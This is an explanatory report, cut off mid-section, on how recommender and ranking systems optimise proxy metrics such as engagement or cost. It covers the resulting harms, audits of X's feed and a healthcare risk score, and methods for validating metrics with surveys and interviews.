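# Reducing harm from proxy metrics in recommender and ranking systems

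## How ranking by a proxy works and how it causes harm

Recommender systems are algorithms that select, order and personalise what people see online, such as posts in a feed, videos, search results, products and accounts to follow. Related ranking systems order people, such as patients who might get extra care or teachers whose jobs are under review. In both cases the operator has a goal that is hard to measure, such as value to the user or a patient's need for care. Software needs a number to optimise, so the operator picks a measurable stand-in, called a proxy metric, such as watch time for satisfaction or test scores for good teaching. The proxy and the goal often move together. Harm occurs when improving the proxy no longer serves the goal, because the system keeps optimising the proxy anyway.

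### One feed request

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academics and industry veterans, divides the work of a recommender into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation narrows the remaining pool to items that might interest the user. This stage must require little computation because the pool may hold billions of items. At YouTube, it leaves hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. Ranking then scores each candidate, and re-ranking adjusts the resulting order for secondary aims such as variety.

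X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, so readers can follow a single request through the system. According to the documentation (X, 2026), the system first loads the user's recent engagement, such as likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts from two sources. The first is a store of recent posts by followed accounts. The second is the rest of the network, where one model turns the user's history into a string of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system takes the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. The platform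 welcomes most of these actions (like, reply, repost, click, linger, follow the author), but the list also includes muting, blocking and reporting.

The ranking formula then collapses the fifteen probabilities into one number:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. After some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the screen, the system sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones and runs a final check for spam and gore.

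The ranking depends heavily on the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X's 2023 formula gave a reply 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. In an invented example, posts A and B each have a 1% chance of a repost. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. On the 2023 weights, A scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.195 and B scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.425, so B ranks higher even though A is five times as likely to get a like. With the reply at 5.0 and the other two weights unchanged, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.17, so B still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. Replies are also an ambiguous signal because, as Moehring and colleagues point out, people comment on things they dislike as well as things they like.

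Real formulas often include hundreds of extra terms and context-dependent adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Some platforms train a neural network to produce the score directly instead of using an explicit sum, but someone still has to decide how much each past behaviour counts in the training data.

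### Four levels of objective

"The platform maximises engagement" can mean at least four things, and Cunningham and colleagues separate them.

| Level | What it governs | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company target | Goals for the whole company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Team target over months | A team's results over 6–12 months, against a holdout group that did not get the team's changes | Change in daily active users, in items viewed, in quality |
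| Launch test | Whether a feature ships, after an A/B test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, in items viewed, in quality |
| Weight in the formula | The position of each item | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

Company leaders usually care most about retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that they would give up a lot of engagement for more retention, and that they rank by engagement because it raises retention. In experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds show 1–9% more long-run daily use than people with chronological feeds, and spend 10–99% more time. These figures slightly overstate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ranked feeds in such experiments also contain the other terms. A click prediction in the formula is therefore a proxy for retention, which is itself a proxy for value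 to the user, and either proxy can fail.

The levels can also conflict. YouTube once lowered the scores of videos that it had classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. A two-week launch test on watch time would probably have led YouTube to reject the change. Facebook saw the opposite pattern when it gave a random group of users a formula with fewer quality terms. After a month those users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than the rest. Cunningham and colleagues take these cases from books and leaked internal documents, so there is little detail, but the two cases agree on the direction of the effect.

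### Why a proxy parts from its goal

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in 1975. Central banks had targeted quantities that had a stable relation to inflation, and in most cases the relation then broke down. Goodhart's law is usually quoted in a later paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, the social scientist Campbell seems to have recognised the pattern first, having seen that people exploit the metrics used to judge them. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) apply the law to machine learning, where training a model means optimising some measure. They give four reasons for the gap between proxy and goal.

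A proxy omits part of what it is meant to measure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied which items in a medical record best predict a later stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a cause. The data recorded a stroke only when someone had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and ended up with a billing code for stroke, so the model largely picked out people who use a lot of health care. Someone without insurance or time off work could have the same illness and not appear in the data. Engagement similarly omits whatever a user cannot judge on sight. Cunningham remarks that if shops sold apples only by how they looked, people would get beautiful apples with little taste. The problem can grow as optimisation improves. A theorem on incomplete objectives gives conditions under which optimising hard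 enough for only some of the things people value lowers the total value they get.

People also adapt to the metric. In the 2000s, England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency department, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. The official share of patients seen within four hours was 90%, compared with 69% in a survey of patients.

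Publishers do the same with feeds. In a small model by Cunningham, an honest publisher runs the most clickable of its true headlines, while a dishonest one runs its most clickable headline whether or not it is true. The most-clicked headlines will then be false more often than the average headline, even though nobody at the platform wanted that. Readers learn to discount headlines that look too good, but because intriguing headlines are sometimes true, readers never discount them completely, and the pattern persists.

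Short-term outcomes are also easier to measure than long-term ones. The bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling, the number of its products each customer holds, to measure long-term customer relationships. Under heavy pressure to raise that number, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without customers' consent, which increased cross-selling but damaged the relationships it was meant to track.

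The last reason concerns the setting in which platforms collect the data. Moehring and colleagues borrow an illustration from Kleinberg and colleagues in which a party guest who is trying to eat better empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host takes this as a sign of what the guest wants and refills the bowl. Clicks and watch time similarly record what users consume, but they give little evidence of users' stated preferences, which are what they would ask for if the platform enquired. Thomas and Uminsky concede that this problem comes from the current online environment, much of which companies designed to be hard to leave, rather than from metrics as such.

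These reasons overlap, and Wells Fargo is as much a case of gaming as of short-termism. Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart failures, which Thomas and Uminsky summarise, cuts the matter more finely:

- regressional: whoever selects on the proxy also selects for the gap between proxy and goal;
- extremal: the relation between the two changes at extreme values;
- causal: the two are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal;
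- adversarial: somebody games the proxy.

Better data might reduce regressional error, but it would not stop publishers from reacting to each new ranking formula.

### Kinds of harm

For individual users, Moehring and colleagues distinguish harmful items, such as encouragement to self-harm, from harmful use, where no single item is objectionable but the total use makes someone lose sleep or becomes compulsive. A recommender can also put users in touch with harassers or predators, and it can spread misused personal information. Spreading this information often harms third parties, since a person whose address or intimate pictures circulate in a feed may not have an account on the platform.

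The EU's Digital Services Act calls harms to society "systemic risks." They tend to be large, arise from feedback between the recommender and users or institutions, damage rights or institutions, and persist after the algorithm is fixed. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Studies of whether social media raise political polarization overall give mixed results, but experiments that compare feeds directly, such as an audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues, find more anger and more hostility toward the other political side in feeds ranked by engagement.

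When a system ranks people for services or jobs, it harms them in a different way, by leading to wrong decisions about them. After some American schools began judging teachers mainly by test scores, teachers and principals in several states altered pupils' results. An honest teacher who took over one of those classes could then appear to have made it worse, and could be fired for it. Essay-grading software used in at least 22 states scores sentence length and vocabulary, among other things, and computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scores well on it.

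Cunningham gives a reason to doubt that a better measure of what users want would solve all of these problems. Clickbait and spam get clicks but drive people away in the long run, so a platform has its own motive to remove them. Abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics are often both engaging and good for retention, and when platforms have surveyed users about such content, the answers have often been more favourable than the platforms hoped. If this is right, a perfect proxy for user preference would remove much of the clickbait but leave a good part of the harm to third parties and society.

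### An experiment on the feedback loop

Ranking also changes the data that go into the next ranking. The best predictors of engagement are often past engagement by the same user on similar items and by other users on the same item. An item that starts high gets clicks partly because of its position, and those clicks then count toward its next ranking. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a model of this loop and then ran it with human participants.

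In the model, users and news items each have a political stance from −2 (extreme left) to +2 (extreme right). A user sees ten ranked items and clicks on one. The chance of clicking on an item is proportional to a position factor times the tendency of users with that stance to click on items with that item's stance. The position factor shrinks by a constant ratio β with each step down the list. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity, or 1 + η if the user also likes or shares it, so η is the reward for active engagement. The same click counts only (1 − λ) times as much in the rankings shown to the other political groups (left, centre or right). Everyone therefore sees the same list when λ = 0, and each group gets its own when λ = 1.

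To measure how users behave, the team showed randomly ordered lists of news items on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change to 432 Americans in May and June 2025. They estimated β at 1.09, which makes an item in first place a little over twice as likely to get the click as the same item in tenth. People at the extremes clicked on news that matched their own stance about 1.5 times as often as expected by chance, and people in the centre about twice as often. People at the extremes liked or shared about half of what they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for moderates and centrists. With η = 100, an average click from someone at the extremes therefore adds around 50 points of popularity, and one from a moderate adds 31 to 41. With η = 0, both add 1.

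The second experiment let the rankings evolve. Its 1,534 participants produced 24 runs of about 253 clicks each, half with neither personalization nor a reward for likes (λ = 0, η = 0) and half with the maximum of both (λ = 1, η = 100). With both at the maximum, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme news from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. The clicks of centrists did not change significantly. Extreme-right items ranked 7.7 on average in the shared list and 3.2 in the list for right-leaning users.

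This is fairly good evidence for the mechanism, and the simulated click patterns correlated closely with the human ones (0.97). The size of the effect is harder to generalize to a real feed, because participants had to choose exactly one article from a list on a contentious topic and a reward of 100 is a very strong setting, although in the simulations extremism and polarization rose steadily with both parameters. The experiment changed both parameters together, so only the simulations support the finding that personalization matters more. There were only three runs per topic and setting, too few for a significance test that treats each run as one observation, but the differences remain when D'Ignazi and colleagues group clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

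They measured clicks rather than opinions, which may be why their result doesn't conflict with *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a set of naturalistic experiments on YouTube. A ranking can change what people read well before it affects their opinions, if it ever does.

### Thomas and Uminsky's proposals

The best-known general answer to proxy harm began with Thomas's 2019 blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, which Thomas and Uminsky's 2020 preprint developed into a three-part framework. The framework recommends that organisations use several metrics, since several are harder to game at once than one. It also recommends combining metrics with qualitative accounts, because nobody can foresee everything users will experience, or therefore know in advance what to count. Finally, it recommends that organisations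 involve the people a metric will affect, both when choosing the metric and afterwards. Thomas thinks most teachers could have predicted the effects of judging them on test scores.

Thomas and Uminsky (2022) published the journal version in *Patterns* under the same title. It adds a fourth proposal, external audits, in which people who do not work for a system's operator examine the system. The preprint's discussion of affected groups already included a basis for this proposal. It cites Slee's argument that an algorithm's owners have the wrong incentives to police it, and that journalists without Facebook's financial interests would be better placed to deal with the ethical problems of its feed.

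Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining a slate of metrics into a single score, but a feed's ranking formula has to do so because it can only sort items by one number. Somebody therefore has to choose how much weight the formula gives each metric. The metrics can stay separate in launch tests and in team and company targets.

Thomas and Uminsky's case studies are evidence that metrics do damage, but the effects of their proposed remedies still need testing, even though they call the framework evidence-based in both versions of the paper. In the preprint, for example, they mention that the law firm Clifford Chance replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, but they give no result. The closest the preprint comes to a test is the English waiting-time survey, where asking patients exposed a gap of 21 percentage points that the official figures had hidden. This is decent evidence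 that a second source can catch gaming, but Thomas and Uminsky do not report whether the waits then got shorter.

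## Checking whether a metric still tracks its goal

A proxy metric that tracks its goal well when an operator adopts it can track it badly two years later. The metric may keep rising even then, so someone has to compare it with evidence from another source to detect the change. Psychologists have long done this with tests for things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to software that scores people.

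### The steps in order

1. Write the goal in words. "Value to the user" is too vague to check, but a survey can cover "posts that users want more of". The people in charge may turn out to want different things. *Building less-flawed metrics* takes the example of education, where the aims include job skills, curiosity, life satisfaction and informed citizenship, and these often conflict.
2. List what the proxy leaves out. A patient's medical costs omit any care the patient needed but never got. Better statistics can't always fill such gaps. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, argue that a platform which records only clicks needs to give users richer ways to respond.
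3. Collect an independent measure of the goal, if only for a sample. Surveys, diagnoses and expert ratings can all serve, as long as their errors have different causes from the proxy's errors. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach expect it to agree with other scores built on arrests, but all of these scores miss crimes that lead to no arrest, so the agreement would be false comfort.
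4. Compare the two measures. An overall correlation is a start, but it is more useful to take people or items with the same proxy score and see whether they also do equally well on the goal.
5. Repeat the comparison by subgroup and among the highest-scoring items. A feed mostly shows items near the top, where the relation tends to be weaker. Suppose that proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution and correlate at 0.7 over all items. Among the 1% of items with the highest proxy scores, the correlation is only about 0.3, because those items barely differ on the proxy any more.
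6. Repeat all of this after each large change. When Twitter began to play videos automatically, for example, watching one presumably became a weaker sign of interest.

### Construct validity

In testing, a construct is something that can't be observed directly, and construct validity is the extent to which a number measures it. Validity is a matter of degree, so no one can establish it once and for all.

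Convergent validity means that a metric agrees with other trusted measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach mention Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who got a low score from a statistical model of pupils' test results, although her principal, colleagues and the parents all thought highly of her. Discriminant validity means that a metric does not correlate with things it isn't supposed to measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) says that tests of social intelligence have trouble meeting this standard because their results correlate highly with those of tests of mental alertness. Predictive validity means that a metric forecasts something related that was not used to calculate it. For example, a measure of need for care should forecast the results of later blood tests.

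A metric must also be reasonably stable for these comparisons to mean much. The same type of model that failed Wysocki scored another experienced teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to build a valid measure of value for Twitter's notifications. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and inferred its probability from what users did, assuming that nobody presses "See less often" on a tweet they value. In one version of the model, most actions seemed to be evidence against value. A click, for instance, lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.32, because people often open a notification to find out what it is before they dismiss it. Once the model allowed for this, a click raised the probability to 0.65 and a reply raised it to 0.93. Milli, Belli and Hardt used these results to check whether the numbers made sense together. They also recommend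 comparing such a measure with users' survey answers, but did not do so themselves.

### A health-care score that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to pick patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing time and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The goal was to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

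The team compared the score with patients' costs and with their health, which they measured from diagnoses and laboratory results. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the score looked fair as a predictor of costs. But it understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, and at any given score Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

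The gap came from unequal spending on equally sick people. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, so a more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced the problem. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to get transport or time off work, and earlier research had found less trust between Black patients and their doctors. People with less access to care also get fewer diagnoses, which weakened the health data in the same way as the stroke records described earlier and probably made the gap look smaller than it was.

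Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in the quantity they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model placed at highest risk.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits, hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
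| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified costly and sick patients fairly well, so ordinary accuracy scores would have given little reason to choose between them. Yet changing the prediction target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, to 26.7%. In a separate simulation, the team replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so 26.7% is probably the better guide to what a new prediction target can achieve.

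Human review did not make up for the poor proxy. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled after doctors reviewed them, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the finding. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost with an index of predicted health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They went on to plan better health measures for a future version of the product. The change was technically easy because the input data and the training process stayed the same. The result is strong evidence that a better prediction target reduces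 misranking on past records, but the 84% does not measure how many patients received more care.

### The audit of Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on Twitter's feed in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets the engagement-ranked feed would have shown them. The team also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. This time-ordered feed reflects the user's choice of accounts, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people follow.

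The participants judged both sets of tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also rated its leaning, its hostility to the other side and how it made them feel about each side. The team preregistered its hypotheses and analysis. The effects below are for the engagement feed relative to the time-ordered feed.

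| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings toward the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings toward their own side | +0.08 |
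| Users want tweets like these | +0.06 |
| Users want tweets like these, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Judging by the survey, the extra time people spend on Twitter with the engagement feed came with almost no gain in what users said they wanted, and a loss on political tweets. A team that looked only at the average of +0.06 would have missed that loss and might have concluded that the proxy was fine.

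Most of these effects are small to moderate, and the feelings are reactions to single tweets. They may not last. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on affective polarization over up to three months. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. GPT-4 labelled the tweets' content separately, and its labels gave qualitatively similar results to the readers', which lends the findings some support.

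Milli and colleagues then built a feed from stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

However, such a feed could leave people with more political content they already agree with. The fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side, and the fall in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side compared with the engagement feed. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell a great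 deal without the extra exposure to the reader's own side. These results come from reordering about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

### A newer check on X

X's feed has changed since 2023. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a different independent measure on data from 715 American users in September and October 2024. They compared the values users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values a language model detected in posts. For each user they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings of values match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

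Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the values that the algorithm was more likely to promote had a correlation of −0.15 with users' values. This correlation also differed by party, at −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans, so the claim that X's feed is misaligned with its users is safe only for Democrats.

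Epstein and colleagues suspect that X's formula promoted posts that conflicted with users' values because it rewarded replies heavily. Users tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but their replies showed little relation to their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people reply to posts to argue with them. The explanation is plausible but thinly supported, since it rests on 961 engagements, few of them replies, by 149 people, and the team did not test it by experiment.

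The result on replies is hard to reconcile with the model by Milli, Belli and Hardt, which treated a reply as strong evidence of value. Their model covered notifications and the other study covered a feed, which may explain some of the difference. The choice of how to measure value probably matters too, because someone who enjoys an argument has no reason to press "See less often", even if the post offends their beliefs.

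### Accuracy scores that ignore dislikes

Developers usually test a new recommender on old data before they show it to anyone. They hide some of each user's past ratings or clicks and count how many of the hidden items that the user liked appear in, say, the model's top 20. Kim, Hwang and Park (2026), in *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, point out that the standard scores give zero credit both to items the user disliked and to items the user never rated. A model therefore loses nothing by recommending a disliked item instead of an unknown one. They propose a penalty:

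signed recall = (liked items in top 20 − γ × disliked items in top 20) / all liked items

With γ = 0, the metric is ordinary recall. Suppose a user liked five of the hidden items. Model A puts two of them in the top 20, along with three items the user disliked. Model B puts the same two there and none of the disliked ones. Ordinary recall is 2/5 = 0.4 for both models. With γ = 1, model A scores −0.2 and model B still scores 0.4.

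Kim and colleagues tested six models designed to learn from dislikes. On four of five datasets, the chance that a model ranked a liked item above a disliked one for the same user was between 0.46 and 0.63, while random ordering would give 0.5. The order of the models also changed between conventional and signed scores. On one short-video dataset, the model with the best conventional score on a measure that gives more credit for higher positions had a negative signed score.

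They then added a term to one model's training that rewards it for telling likes from dislikes, and used the result in its ranking. The signed score nearly tripled on a dataset of product reviews with no loss of ordinary accuracy, and improved on three others with a small loss. On the fifth, where dislikes outnumber likes six to one, no setting improved the signed score without losing too much accuracy.

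Signed scores are easy to adopt because a developer only has to change a formula in the test code, but they are only as good as the labels. Kim and colleagues counted any rating below 4 as a dislike, even a lukewarm 3, and on the two video datasets they inferred likes and dislikes from clicks and viewing time. On those datasets, the new score compares one engagement signal with another, which gives the same false reassurance as the arrest data. Signed scores also leave unrated items at zero. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) explains that many of these are items the user never had a chance to see, and that treating them as irrelevant biases the results.

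### Are stated preferences any better?

Survey answers are proxies too, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) says the same of most metrics. Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose (revealed preferences) over what they say, because what people say may not predict what they do. Cues about what the researcher hopes to hear can also change people's answers. If these problems are bad enough, the −0.18 in the Twitter audit could reflect a fault in the survey rather than the feed.

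One concern is that survey results may depend on how the question is worded. Platforms have asked users "How interested are you in this post?", while Milli and colleagues asked whether users wanted to be shown tweets like a given tweet. A person can be very interested in a report of a plane crash without wanting to see more like it, so the two questions would probably produce different rankings. Their audit used only one wording, so it can't show how much the wording affects the results. An operator could test this with little effort by randomly splitting a sample in half and asking each half a different question.

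Self-flattery is harder to deal with. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study in which both men and women overstated their height on dating sites. Men did so more often and by more, so the errors don't cancel out between groups. When asked about a feed, people would probably understate their appetite for hostile posts, which would exaggerate the gap between engagement and preference. Some evidence suggests that this effect is limited. Participants in the Twitter audit were content to keep attacks on the other side, and people gave unexpectedly mild answers about abusive posts in platforms' own surveys. Neither is a direct test, though, and people may not be embarrassed to dislike their political opponents.

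Revealed preferences can also be misleading. Twitter users have liked tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely. People also scroll quickly, and Agan and colleagues argue that algorithms trained on quick reactions copy biases that people would reject on reflection. On Facebook, they found that ranking by engagement increased exposure to posts from users' own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it. The Twitter audit found the reverse for political groups. Perhaps people still endorse favouring their own party after they stop to think. If so, surveys may show what users want better than engagement does, but still be a poor guide to making politics less hostile.

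Neither kind of preference can serve as the final standard, but an operator can still learn a lot from two flawed measures if their flaws differ. Nutrition researchers know that people misreport what they eat, so they can measure food intake or nutrients in the body directly. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise used blood tests alongside diagnoses. A feed operator might ask users about a post, ask again a week later in different words, and check whether they have since muted the author. Many platforms now put predicted survey answers into their ranking formulas. These platforms also need to keep some other measure of the goal out of the formula so that they can check the answers against it.

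## Using interviews and user reports to find harms that metrics miss

The checks described so far compare one number with another, so they can only find harms that someone has already thought to measure. Qualitative evidence, meaning what people say or write in their own words, can reveal others. It includes interviews, open-ended complaints, accounts by moderators and other staff, and diaries of what people saw in a feed and how it affected them. It also includes think-aloud sessions, in which people explain their reasoning while they use a product or answer a question.

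*Recommend Me?* (Smith, Satwani and colleagues, 2024) reports on focus groups with six content creators and seven dating-app users, all people whom recommenders rank. One participant who wanted to meet women kept getting likes from men. Another got a racist message from someone outside the groups he had chosen to meet. An app that counts likes and messages would probably record both as engagement. The creators mostly complained that too few people saw their work, while the dating-app users complained that the wrong people saw their profiles. A metric that counts more exposure as better for everyone would therefore give misleading results for dating apps.

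Interviews can also suggest causes. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) ran workshops with staff of Kiva, a nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. One employee guessed that lenders favour borrowers whose photo shows a large, clear, smiling face. An analyst could see from Kiva's records that some borrowers wait longer for their money, but would have little reason to look at the photos unless someone suggested it.

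Numbers also leave out the context they came from. *The Limits of Data*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that information has to lose this context to be portable between people with different backgrounds. *Qualitative humanities research is crucial to AI* (Bartolo and Thomas, 2022) gives the example of testing software for racial bias, where someone first has to ask whether the race in each record came from a census form, a police officer's guess or an annotator.

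### Running a study

A study of this kind tries to find as many sorts of problem as possible, not to estimate how common each one is, so researchers sample for variety. *Trust and Friction* (2025), a study of the Fediverse (a network of independently run social media servers), selected 23 users who differed in gender, in the size and topic of their server, and in whether they ran one. Open calls are easier but tend to produce a narrower group. Smith and colleagues recruited that way and acknowledge that their participants, who were mostly white and female, probably missed problems that other people have. Recruiting people who have quit the platform also helps, since some of them may have left because of the harm.

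Interview questions work best when they start from an actual incident. In interviews of 27 to 73 minutes for *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025), the interviewer asked about the most serious incident of abuse that the participant felt comfortable discussing, then about its effects, and then about the platform's response. Smith and colleagues deliberately left "unfair" undefined, so participants had to use their own definitions, but some found the word hard to interpret.

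Interview questions can change during a study. *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning on Social Media* (2025) rewrote its interview guide after six of fifteen interviews, by which point it had found no meaningful difference between trigger warnings and content warnings. It also told participants before they consented that distressing topics might come up.

To code the answers, a researcher labels each passage by its subject, reuses the label when a later passage fits, and groups the labels into themes. In the dating-app and creator study, one researcher labelled the passages, then three discussed the themes until they agreed. A second person who codes some transcripts independently can catch idiosyncratic readings. *Paradigm shifts* warns that different AI systems may produce different results, so the same precaution makes sense with AI tools.

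Researchers usually stop interviewing at saturation, the point where new interviews only repeat themes they have already heard. Saturation applies only to the kind of person in the sample, so nine interviews with successful musicians might reach it without revealing the problems of musicians who gave up.

A finding then has to be turned into a claim that data could contradict. Smith and colleagues asked each participant to design a metric by saying what data it would need, which groups to compare, and which results would count as fair or unfair. The participant who kept getting likes from men proposed a "categorical rejection rate", the share of profiles an app shows a user that the user would never consider. If the app shows her 200 profiles and 30 belong to men, the rate is 15%. She wanted the metric to focus on marginalised users, which suggests the hypothesis that the rate is higher for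 LGBTQ+ users than for others. An operator could check this in its logs. A creator proposed that average exposure should differ by no more than 5% between demographic groups. Participants had trouble justifying such thresholds, and one called them arbitrary.

### From musicians' interviews to a metric

In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine musicians of different genres, ages and levels of fame, using 11 guiding questions, and also tested a metric on data. The musicians generally opposed steering listeners toward particular genres, but all nine thought platforms should promote music by women. One suggested doing so gradually, because listeners might otherwise dislike the change and leave.

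Seven of the nine musicians were men, so their agreement was not simply self-interest. However, the interviewers raised gender in follow-up questions, so the answers are good evidence that these musicians support the idea but weaker evidence that it would have been their first complaint.

Listeners mostly play what is near the top of a list, so the team measured how far down each user's recommendations the first woman and the first man appeared. They used listening records from 112,291 users of the music site Last.fm and a common algorithm that learns from the listening habits of all users. On average, the first man appeared at position 1.6 and the first woman at 7.8, where 1 is the top of the list. Women made up 25.4% of the recommended artists and 25.3% of users' previous listening, so comparing only these shares would not have revealed the gap in position.

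About half of the gap in position between the first man and the first woman arises because the data contain fewer women. When Ferraro and colleagues recommended artists at random, the first man appeared at position 1.3 on average and the first woman at 4.3. The rest of the gap could arise because the algorithm places women lower, or because some listeners play almost only men and get similar recommendations. The average position can't separate these explanations.

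The team then tested a remedy that follows the musicians' request for gradual change. It moves every male artist down the list by a fixed number of places. In each of 20 simulated rounds, every user listened to all ten recommended artists, and the algorithm then learned from the result.

| Places each man moves down | Loss on a standard accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
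| 20 | 15.0% |

Ferraro and colleagues favoured a shift of seven places, which gave women and men a good balance of top positions in the long run. It also raised women's share of recommendations almost 2 percentage points above their share of past listening, while a shift of 20 places raised it by more than 6. As the rounds went on, the algorithm recommended more women even before re-ranking. But the simulated users played whatever was recommended, so the simulation couldn't test the musician's worry that real listeners would leave. Ferraro and colleagues call a study with real listeners a crucial next step.

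### Testing a survey question on eight people

Think-aloud interviews are an inexpensive way to address the survey-wording problem from the previous section. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used them at Meta to develop a question about how likely users are to return to a platform for more posts like one they have just seen. They recruited eight Americans, half of them women and half infrequent users, for sessions of about 30 minutes.

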